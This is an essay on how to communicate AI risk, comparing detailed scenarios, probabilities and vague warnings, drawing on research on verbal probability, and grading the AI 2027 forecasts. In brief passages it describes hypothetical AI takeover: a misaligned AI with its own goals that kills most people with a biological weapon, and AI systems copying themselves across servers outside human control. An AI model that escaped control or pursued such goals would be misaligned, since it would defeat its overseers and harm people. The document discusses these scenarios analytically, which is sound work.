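# Communicating AI risk through scenarios: concrete forecasts, vague warnings and anchoring

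## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

Communicating AI risk means telling people outside the field what harm advanced AI might do, how it would come about and how likely it is. Most warnings concern two kinds of AI that nobody has built yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be about as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would be much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. People who warn about these systems have no past cases to point to, so they have to describe one possible future in detail with dates and actors, give a probability, or say in general terms that AI may turn out very badly. The choice affects what readers picture, how likely they think it is and how uncertain they remain.

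A scenario is a description of a sequence of events that shows one way the future could go. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. "There is a 20% chance that the first AGI appears in 2028" is a forecast. A short account of how a company trains such a system in 2028, loses control of it and calls in the government is a scenario. Anyone can check the forecast later, at least as part of a large set of similar ones. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that those given 20% happen about a fifth of the time. A reader cannot tell from the scenario alone whether its author gives it one chance in three or one in a million.

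### From RAND to Shell to AI

According to strategy+business, Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, began telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. The word "scenario" came from theatre and film. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) repeat a story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word because "screenplay" lacked dignity, and that Kahn liked it because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting.

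Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined scenarios as attempts to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation. To critics who found scenarios misleading, he replied that analysts do not use them to predict. He wanted scenarios to make analysts more disciplined. An analyst who stays with abstract considerations can skip the details, since no particular set of details seems worth working through. Writing out even a few arbitrary cases forces the analyst to deal with them.

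Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, brought the scenario method into business, according to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009). Wack complained that forecasts tend to be wrong when a company needs them most. *Three decades of scenario planning in Shell* (2005) attributes this to forecasters' usual assumption that tomorrow's world will be much like today's. Shell ran its first scenario exercise in 1967, and Wack later claimed that its 1972 scenarios had let the company foresee the jump in oil prices after the embargo of 1973–74, a claim that made the method famous. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, treats that claim as the beginning of a myth. It reports that Shell also gave the first batch of scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the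 threat it saw in OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and hoped to convince governments and the public that the big oil companies had a lasting role.

The planners disagreed from the start about whether to give scenarios probabilities. Wilson's team put rough probabilities on its four futures for the American consumer market. Wack refused to put any on Shell's two futures for oil because they would then look like forecasts, and most practitioners followed him. Millett, who worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, mostly with a method that computes probabilities, argues that numbers often help. Planners may promise to treat all their scenarios equally, but in his experience they come to favour the ones they find most interesting, which typically reflect the company's biases and wishes. This is a consultant's testimony about his own method, not an experiment. Ordinary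 readers may well have a similar problem, supplying a probability of their own when the author gives none.

Wack's view shaped the standard definition of a scenario. Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 published definitions and counted the words in them. In their composite definition, a scenario is a plausible story about the future and about forces outside the planner's control, and it belongs to a set of meaningfully different stories. "Possible" appears 26 times in the collected definitions and "plausible" 19, while "probable" and "likely" are not among the 26 most common terms. Most of the definitions come from the Shell tradition, which emphasizes plausibility, so the count partly reflects that school's preference. Climate scientists use the word similarly. The preface to the IPCC's *Workshop on the Use of Scenarios in the Sixth Assessment Report* (2023) calls scenarios "neither predictions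 nor forecasts".

People who worry about AI took up scenarios, as Wack did, because the future they were planning for was hard to forecast. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, argued that experts disagree widely about AI and that their answers shift with the wording of the question. Forecasters prefer to start from how often similar events have happened, but there have been no earlier transitions to AGI. In one long tournament, specialists and skilled generalist forecasters debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without converging. The group recommended that strategists test their plans against several plausible futures and also use scenarios to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

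In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, published *What 2026 looks like*, a single detailed story about the next five years of AI. It got many things wrong, but it anticipated models that reason in written steps and sweeping export controls on AI chips. He and his co-authors intended his next scenario as a prediction.

### Predictive, exploratory and prescriptive scenarios

Kahn would not have called a prediction a scenario. Many practitioners do, and Lena Börjeson and colleagues went along with them in *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), which sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target. Predictive scenarios show what the authors expect, exploratory scenarios show what could happen, and prescriptive scenarios (the futures literature usually says "normative") show what the authors recommend. AI has examples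 of each:

- Predictive: the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and four others, describes how an American company develops AI that surpasses all humans at all tasks by the end of 2027, and the authors give "predictive accuracy" as their goal.
- Exploratory: the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* lays out five futures, from a stalled technology to an explosive one, with two endings each, so that policymakers can test their policies against all of them.
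- Prescriptive: the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and the authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, written by the same group fifteen months apart, are both long, dated, step-by-step stories, but the years in their titles mean different things. The group thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI. It wants governments to hold back superintelligence until 2040, which in the second story would arrive in 2030 without government action. A reader who sees only the titles could easily mistake *AI 2040* for a revised forecast.

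Another mistake is to count the bad endings in a set of exploratory scenarios and treat their share as the probability of disaster. The ten scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, for example, were chosen partly for relevance. The team began with 25 factors, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible combinations. It discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into a handful of types. Sometimes it excluded futures for relevance alone. It left out those in which anyone can download powerful models but there is no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

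A predictive scenario is closer to a forecast, but it still isn't one. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to make the main points the most likely ones and then had to fill in details it knew were unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals. The story therefore mixes claims in which the team had very different degrees of confidence. The blog Forecasting AI Futures raises the same problem with AI scenarios more generally, saying that in some of them a reader cannot tell the well-founded parts from the wild guesses.

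A predictive scenario can be compared with events. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The same comparison would be a weaker test of a set of scenarios that includes both a plateau and an explosion, because at least one ending would nearly always look about right.

### Mode, median and 80% interval

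Forecasts of when AI will reach a defined level of capability go by the name of AI timelines. Behind a phrase like "AGI by 2030" there is usually a whole spread of probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives the following figures for the arrival of the first AGI (an invented example):

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
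| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 12% | 57% |
| Later | 43% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely value, here 2028. The 43% in the last row is larger, but the forecaster spreads it over many years, each of which gets less than 20%. A newspaper could report this forecast as "AGI in 2028", and the forecaster would have to agree that no other year is more likely, even though they think there is a 70% chance that 2028 ends without AGI.

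The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The running total is 45% at the end of 2029 and 57% a year later, so the median falls in 2030, around the end of May if the 12% spreads evenly over the year. The median is later than the mode because AGI can arrive much later than 2028 but only a little earlier, which makes the distribution lopsided.

The mode and the median would stay the same if the forecaster moved the whole 43% from the 2030s and 2040s to the 2080s and 2090s. An 80% interval, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, would show the difference. Here it begins at the end of 2027, when the running total reaches 10%. The table doesn't determine where it ends, but if the forecaster puts 33 of the last 43 percentage points before the end of 2045 and 10 after it, the interval ends at the end of 2045.

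Real AI timelines have this shape too. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the team never felt confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. That was the modal year, and when the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that even Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect AGI soon, has a broad distribution; for certain AI capabilities, his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. When Ord spoke to the podcast host Wiblin in August 2026, his own median for AI that could transform the world was 2038, but he declined to rule it out within nine months.

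Some forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has given its dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments to slow development could agree with all of these conditional forecasts and still expect AGI later.

### Two kinds of vagueness, two goals

A warning can be vague about probability, using words like "could" and "may", or about content, leaving open what would happen. "AI may cause great harm" is vague in both ways. "There is a 10% chance that AI causes great harm by 2040" gives a probability but is still vague about content, since two people could agree on the number while one thinks of mass unemployment and the other of human extinction. A detailed story about what could happen has the opposite problem. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, for example, contain many dates and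 events but no odds.

Even a careful forecaster may be able to estimate the probability of an event but know little about its consequences. The blog Forecasting AI Futures gives a 70% probability that AI systems will be copying themselves from server to server, outside anyone's control, at some point before 2030. The consequences are much less certain in its account. The world might barely notice, or the damage might run to trillions of dollars. The blog explains the difference by separating randomness from ignorance. The 70% mostly reflects chance in how events will turn out, whereas a number for the consequences would mostly reflect a lack of knowledge, although readers could not tell this from the percentages alone.

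How much either kind of vagueness matters depends on the communicator's goal. One goal is to make people worry, pay attention or support a law. Another is to give them an accurate picture of what may happen and how likely it is. Kahn wanted scenarios to do some of both. He wrote that they call attention, "sometimes dramatically and persuasively", to a larger range of possibilities, though he conceded that they may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave out. *AI 2027* says that it is not an exhortation, and a few lines later expresses the hope that it will start a conversation about steering towards good futures.

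The two goals can conflict, and an estimate can become more accurate in one respect and less accurate in another. For example, a reader who expects AGI in the next century might read a vivid story set in 2028 and become sure that AGI will arrive that year. The story has moved her. If the invented forecast above is the best available, her central guess has also improved, since 2028 is far closer than 2100 to the forecast's median of 2030. But she now ignores the 70% chance that 2028 passes without AGI, and the story's date may keep influencing her later estimates, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

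A survey that asked a reader only whether she is more worried, or more in favour of regulation, would make the story look like a success. To find the story's other effects on her, the researchers would have to ask for her probabilities and compare them with a reference forecast or with what its writers believe, because no one knows the correct answer for AI risk.

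## What is lost when a warning about AI stays vague?

Since at least the 1960s, researchers have asked readers what probability they think a text conveys, though they have mostly tested single words rather than whole stories. The work grew out of a misunderstanding at the CIA. In March 1951 the agency's Board of National Estimates, which wrote joint forecasts for American intelligence, said that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a Board member, what odds the Board had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman, who had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ran from 20%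 to 80%.

The second discovery troubled Kent more than the first, because the Board had published more than two dozen estimates by then and its members had perhaps never agreed on any of them. A joint statement on AI risk can hide disagreement in the same way, since people who put the chance of disaster at 2% and people who put it at 60% can all sign a sentence saying AI "could" cause one.

### Which words carry a probability?

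Kent's remedy was a short table, made with a colleague, Max Foster, that matched phrases to odds. Their first version had 11 phrases, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so they started again from the numbers and kept five. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Kent wanted readers to notice that "unlikely" still left about one chance in four, so an AI researcher who called a catastrophe unlikely in his sense would be giving an alarming estimate.

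Kent gave "possible" no number. He reserved it for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted writers to stop adding adjectives to it, as in "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility". The word alone might then prompt readers to make contingency plans, if writers had not dulled them with trivial possibilities. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted. They liked "may well" because it let a writer hint at odds he could not defend openly. They also argued that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent deplored this but admitted it was true.

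Most professional readers do seem willing to attach numbers to words. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, describes a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who gave the chances out of 100 that they associated with 41 expressions. Only one of the 303 rejected numbers for all of them, although people who disliked the idea may not have replied. The analysts agreed closely on some expressions and hardly at all on others:

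| Expression | Most frequent answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% |
| Likely | 70 | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% |
| May | 50 | 73% |
| Might | 50 | 66% |
| Could | 50 | 60% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% |

Wark defined consensus as at least 70% of answers falling within 10 points of the most frequent one. By that standard, "may" barely passes and "could" fails. The result for "may" is doubtful, because Wark recorded a range as its average, so an analyst who thought "may" fits anything from 10 to 90 counted as a 50. Most answers ran from 10 to 80 for "possibly" and from 25 to 95 for "serious possibility".

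The policy officers tended to take the words to mean lower probabilities than the analysts did, as the State Department had in 1951, so a warning may seem weaker to an official than the expert intended. Respondents also interpreted vague dates differently. "The next few years", a common phrase in talk about AI, meant two to three years to 19% of them, two to four to 30% and two to five to 34%.

Misreadings like these can have consequences. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) quotes an account of a General Gray, who still regretted in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. Gray thought one of the project's key misunderstandings was over the word "fair", as the Joint Chiefs of Staff had used it.

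### The IPCC's fixed vocabulary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a table similar to Kent's. It tells its authors to write "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 people from a university community 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group had no guidance, while another could open the IPCC's table with a click at any time. Only 3% of the first group and 6% of the second gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%.

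That is a strict test, since a reader who answered "88 to 97" would fail it. Some sentences were also hard to follow, such as one saying it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But readers' best estimates often missed too, always in the direction of 50%. Budescu and colleagues describe an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that others understand the word as they do.

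Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), found the same tendency to read the phrases as closer to the middle of the scale in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Participants who saw the number in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", gave readings that fitted the guidelines more often, about twice as often for the most extreme words. Their readings also varied less between people and between languages.

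*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) recommended printing a numerical range beside every probability term. Report authors with good evidence could narrow the range, for example from 60–85% to 65–75%. Budescu also wanted to move the boundaries between the terms. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) had derived new boundaries from ordinary usage. When the team applied boundaries based on American answers to British and Australian ones, the share of interpretations that fell within the defined ranges rose from 26% to around 40%, so most still fell outside them.

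The pull towards 50% could weaken a warning that an AI disaster is very likely and exaggerate a small risk. If a researcher writes "very unlikely" to mean 5%, for example, readers may think of a higher figure.

### Why "unlikely" sounds like "no"

The same readers may nevertheless dismiss the risk, because words do more than stand in for numbers. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In the first, 301 British residents put every phrase at between 15% and 19% on average, yet they responded to the phrases very differently:

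- Participants completed a sentence about a flood. Of those who read that it was unlikely, 91% chose a reason why it would not happen (the area is far from the river), against 43% for "a small probability".
- They imagined a televised discussion in which a climate scientist calls a rise of 3 °C unlikely. Of these participants, 53% thought that the scientist was disagreeing with the others. When the scientist spoke of a small probability, 26% thought so.
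- They picked a sea-level rise from a graph to complete the forecast. With "unlikely", 61% picked a value outside the range of the projections, against 21% with "a small probability".

A later experiment attributed the forecasts to the IPCC and added a numerical version. Participants who read that warming was unlikely to reach 3 °C guessed that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree. Those who read "a small probability" guessed 59, and those who read "a 10–33% probability" guessed 62. Like "a small probability", the numerical version directed attention to the chance that the warming would happen. 79% of its readers focused on that chance, compared with 34% of those who read "unlikely".

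It is less clear whether the wording makes people more worried. Concern did not differ between the versions in that experiment, but in the next one it was higher for "a small probability" than for "unlikely". Juanchich and colleagues also found that the wording had less effect on perceived agreement when the forecast went beyond what participants expected. A forecast that AI kills everyone probably goes beyond what many people expect, so the effect may be weaker there. Still, "a small chance" is as easy to write as "unlikely", and readers take the two to mean nearly the same probability.

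### Wide ranges, narrow ranges and single figures

Numbers can be vague too. "AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2100" is more likely to be right than "AGI will arrive between 2029 and 2032", because the wide range contains the narrow one, but it is much less useful to a planner. Psychologists describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness.

Many people do not see a forecast with a wide range as the safer claim. In five experiments reported in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019), 923 students and online workers compared forecasts from two teams of climate scientists. One team might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4 °C and the other 2.2 to 5.4 °C. Participants mostly chose the narrow forecast when asked which conveyed more certainty. When asked which was more likely or more certain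 to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide one, which is the logical answer. In one experiment, participants also thought the team with the narrow range had more expertise. In a sixth experiment, 105 students in Oslo were given explanations of both ways of thinking and still found it slightly more intuitive that a wide range signals uncertainty.

This is awkward for anyone who forecasts AGI honestly. Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% interval for certain AI capabilities runs from 2027 to after 2050, and many readers may take that to mean he doesn't know. A commentator who names one year will sound more expert, even if nobody can tell whether that year is a mode, a median or a guess. However, the participants saw ranges without probabilities, and Løhre and colleagues mention another study in which most people judged a wide range labelled 90% more certain than a narrow one labelled 50%. They suggest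 giving both a narrow and a wide range, though this makes the message more complicated.

Credibility also depends on why people think the outcome is uncertain. *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, a conference talk by Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), compared questions that seem knowable, given enough information, with questions that seem to depend on chance. In one study, 199 participants rated people who had stated the combined score of a basketball game, either as an exact number or as a range. Participants preferred narrower answers when the game had taken place three days earlier, but when it was still to come that evening, they preferred a moderate range to both an exact score and a very wide range. In another study, 700 participants looked at a share's past performance before choosing between applicants for a trading job. Applicants who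 gave ranges appealed more to participants who saw a chart of relative changes, which makes the share look more random, than to those who saw a chart of prices.

Rude and colleagues did not ask about AI, but their results suggest which readers might find a range of dates for AGI credible. Readers who believe that company insiders know when AGI will arrive will probably trust a single year, while those who think the date depends on politics, chip supplies and luck may find a single year suspicious. A forecaster could therefore explain the sources of uncertainty before giving the range.

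A range might also protect the forecaster later. *Anchors aweigh*, a 2026 Bank of England working paper, describes this trade-off for central banks. Showing uncertainty may reduce a forecast's immediate influence on the public, but it may prepare people for the inevitable errors. The paper notes that direct evidence for the later benefit is scarce. People who name a year for AGI face the same trade-off, and most of the years they name will be wrong.

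### What numbers do to decisions

Intelligence officials have long worried that decision makers will see numbers as scientific and take risks on thin evidence. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 national security professionals, most of them military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In the first of two experiments, participants read about proposed operations such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, others that there was a 65% chance. Both versions stressed that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information.

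The numbers made people more cautious. Among online participants, average support for the operations fell by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. Among 199 students on a military education programme, support for the raid fell from 5.3 to 4.5, and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.1 to 4.1. In the other professional group, support fell by only 0.1 overall, which could easily be chance. The evidence that numbers increase caution is therefore stronger for the public than for professionals, but no group became bolder overall.

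Friedman and colleagues do not know whether participants thought harder about the risks or simply disliked acting on numbers. With AI, the effect would also depend on which action the reader is considering. A percentage might make an official warier of letting a company release a powerful system, or warier of the costly regulation that the warning recommends. A campaigner whose only goal is to get a law passed might even do better without a number.

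Producing numbers was harder than reading them. In the second experiment, participants used either percentages or seven fixed phrases to judge 35 statements, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Error scores were 14% worse with percentages than with phrases among the professionals and 11% worse among the online participants, mainly because those using percentages too often gave answers near 0% or 100%. The better half of each group did about equally well with either method, so the errors may be due to a lack of practice or effort. Training seems to help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) finds that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials. AI researchers who have never checked their forecasts against events may well need training too.

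### The charge of false precision

A leading textbook on intelligence work warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar objection in 2024, arguing that estimates of existential risk from AI, including the risk of human extinction, are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike by counting past impacts and calculating orbits, but for the effects of advanced AI they have no record of similar events and no purely physical system to model.

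Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that everyone makes claims about the future, including people who refuse to put numbers on them. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a risk as "negligible", which is a low probability without a figure. A government that ignores AI risk is also acting on such an estimate. When the estimate is given only as a vague word, readers can't tell what probability the writer has in mind, so they can't dispute it.

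Hickman's example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021 *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't invade, and in late January President Biden spoke of a "distinct possibility", one of the phrases Kent had wanted to abolish. Readers would find it hard to tell from these statements how much the danger had grown. Over the same weeks the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% to 45%, and on 11 February it reached 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February. One success on a question with a deadline a year away is little evidence that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction, but the numbers did let readers follow how forecasters changed their minds.

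This reply answers only part of the objection, because a percentage alone doesn't show what evidence supports it. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser separate the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in that probability. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance after a rigorous study of a close race, or after no study at all. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable opinions differ and how much new information could change the estimate. In an experiment with national security officials, each of these separately affected how participants judged a decision.

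Analysts can judge something very likely on thin evidence. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he had low confidence in this judgement because the agency could not find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. If Hayden had expressed his doubts as a lower probability or with a vaguer word, Bush could not have known that the analysts were nearly certain but had little evidence.

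Kent's "possible", with no modifier, is still the honest word for a writer who cannot say whether the chance is nearer 1% or 90%. Few people who warn about AI can be that unsure, because they have at least judged the risk large enough to be worth their time.

### One warning in three forms

The figures in these versions of a warning are invented:

- "AI could kill more than a million people before 2040."
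- "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill more than a million people before 2040."
- "I put the chance that AI will kill more than a million people before 2040 at about 10%, and I think informed people could defend anything from 3% to 20%. This is a judgement, because nothing comparable has happened. The low figure assumes that governments test the strongest systems before release, and the high one that they don't. If an AI-run cyberattack cut off a country's electricity for a day, I would move towards 20%."

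The version with "could" specifies the event and the deadline but gives no useful indication of the odds. Hickman imagines two people, one who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. If they disagreed as much about this event, both could accept the sentence without noticing that their estimates differ by a factor of 100,000. Nothing that happened by 2040 could prove the sentence wrong.

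If a warning gave a figure such as "10%", two people with different estimates would see at once that they disagreed, and an official could compare the risk with others. But readers would not know whether the figure came from a model or from a few hours' thought, and it might pull their own estimates towards it either way.

The long version adds the three things that Friedman and Zeckhauser list under confidence: the state of the evidence, the spread of reasonable opinion and the news that would change the estimate. It also gives readers something to dispute besides the number, such as whether governments will test AI systems. But it takes longer to read, some readers will take the range as a sign of ignorance, and a headline writer may keep only the 20%. Even this version doesn't explain how AI would kill a million people.

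## What does a detailed scenario add that a probability does not?

A scenario such as *AI 2027* sets out a sequence of steps, so readers can pick out the ones they doubt, which they can't do with a percentage alone. In the ending its authors think more likely, an American company automates its own programming early in 2027 and China steals the system. By the end of that year the AI surpasses humans at everything and has goals of its own. Staff have noticed warning signs, but a committee from the company and the government decides to carry on because China is only months behind. By 2030 robots run the economy and the AI can do without people, so it kills almost all of them with a biological weapon.

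Any of these steps could be wrong, but a reader can now say which one. The authors also believe that writing them down improved their own thinking.

### What writers learn from their own story

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, invited people to write plausible histories of the coming years, criticize the weak points in one another's drafts and try again. One of his sample objections was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" He wrote *What 2026 looks like* for this workshop, describing 2022, then assuming that it had all happened before describing 2023, and so on. He explained that writing out a concrete example sometimes changes the writer's mind about how plausible a possibility is.

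The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, then scrapped the draft and started again. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people.

The team learned the most from writing the hopeful ending. Lifland told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that the team tried for a while to write a version in which humanity gets more than two or three months to make AI safe. They could not find geopolitical assumptions they believed, so humanity is luckier in the published version than it should be. A forecaster who gives a good outcome a 30% chance without writing it out may not notice that they can't describe a plausible one.

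A failure like this is also evidence about the writers. The same group later wrote a scenario with a long delay, *AI 2040*, although it is a recommendation and so doesn't have to be the most likely course of events. Still, failing to write a scenario is weaker evidence against that scenario than it may feel to people who have spent weeks trying.

Writing a scenario one period at a time can also make it too normal. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of a shocking event. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include one, because a shock is unlikely in any given month. But the chance of at least one shock in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few crazy events for this reason, although each additional one would have given critics something to mock.

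### Scenario scrutiny

The group has turned the exercise into a test for policies. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The group's own example is a pause agreed between the United States and China:

1. Put the policy into a story. The team wanted the two countries to stop before either had a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best company engineer can do, only much faster and more cheaply.
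2. Ask what happens next, and whether everyone is following their incentives. Two countries that would otherwise be racing will probably look for ways to break the agreement, so each will want to check on the other.
3. Look for anything the story needs and doesn't have. A robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying it, and much of that technology did not exist.
4. Go back and repair the story. The team added an earlier crash programme to develop the technology, which also changed its view of what governments should do first.
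5. Ask "what if?" For example, what if AI is much harder to make safe than expected, or China has time to build its own supply chain for chips?

No one would have known to start work on verification from an estimate such as "there is a 25% chance that the two countries agree to a pause".

The same questions also show where slogans are incomplete. Many American strategies amount to beating China to AGI, and the group responds with a question from the writer Gwern, "Then what?" If America had AGI a year before China, would it sabotage the Chinese projects, sell China a licence or simply enjoy the economic growth? Laws that make developers pay for harm would also have little effect in the scenario *AI 2027* describes, because the leading company has to choose between trusting a system that may be working against it and letting a rival two months behind overtake it. The prospect of a lawsuit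 would hardly affect that choice. The group accepts that such laws may still help with other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI.

Passing the test proves little. The AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which a client should demand but which isn't enough to win the contract. The group also concedes that writers can grow more confident while remaining confused about parts they glossed over. When a reader objected that President Trump does not follow incentives, the group answered that a plan may depend on a leader behaving irrationally, as long as its author argues that he will.

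I find this the most convincing argument for detail, and it holds even if the scenario is unlikely, because the missing verification technology would be a problem in many futures besides the one the team wrote about.

### Critics and lay readers

Detail also gives critics specific claims to dispute, which a sentence like "governments should slow AI down" does not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, says that the way to get thoughtful criticism is to "post the wrong answer (at length) on the internet" and then listen. Larsen (2026) gives an example in *Plan A*. Tom Davidson objected that the plan in *AI 2040* leaves the world with many extra chips that regulators keep away from the most dangerous research, and that companies could quickly switch them to that research if the rules broke down. Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*,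 suggested a variant that limits the chips themselves.

Writing an alternative scenario takes much more work than criticizing an existing one. Lifland and his co-authors offered prizes for alternatives, but he told Filan he was disappointed by how few good ones followed.

Lifland thinks the danger feels more real to lay readers in a story than in an abstract argument, and that they are more likely to read a story to the end. For this reason, the team had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite several drafts. Lifland also believes that people who came to AI safety through *AI 2027* probably have a clearer picture of the threat than they otherwise would, though this is an author's impression of his own readers rather than a measurement.

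A scenario can make an outcome seem more certain than its authors think it is. In the race ending of AI 2027, nearly everyone dies. Yet Lifland, who co-wrote it, puts the chance that a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers didn't intend, would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

### How the 2021 scenario did

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. His 2021 scenario is old enough for this. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader graded its 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024:

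| Year | Totally correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Totally incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The evaluator was surprised that over half of the predictions were completely right, since Kokotajlo had offered the story as only one possible future. Scott Alexander thought the story could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the period, as he wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, but by then he was a co-author of the sequel.

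The record is impressive but hard to interpret. Five of the seven clear errors fall in 2024, the last year graded, so accuracy may have been falling as the story moved further from the date of writing. Kokotajlo attached no probabilities, so nobody can check his calibration or tell how many of the 19 hits were easy to predict. There is probably some selection too, since other people were invited to write futures for the same workshop and his is the one people still grade.

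### The pace of *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared the first nine months of *AI 2027* with actual events and summarised each numerical prediction as a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that the world is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. At 0.65, the world takes ten months to get as far as the scenario does in six and a half.

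In February 2026 they put the overall pace at roughly 65% and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. The individual results varied a great deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best system reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted, but its valuation lagged.
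- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace.
- AI was speeding up the companies' own software research much less than predicted. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained the very low score here, 17%, mostly by a change of mind about the starting point. They had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

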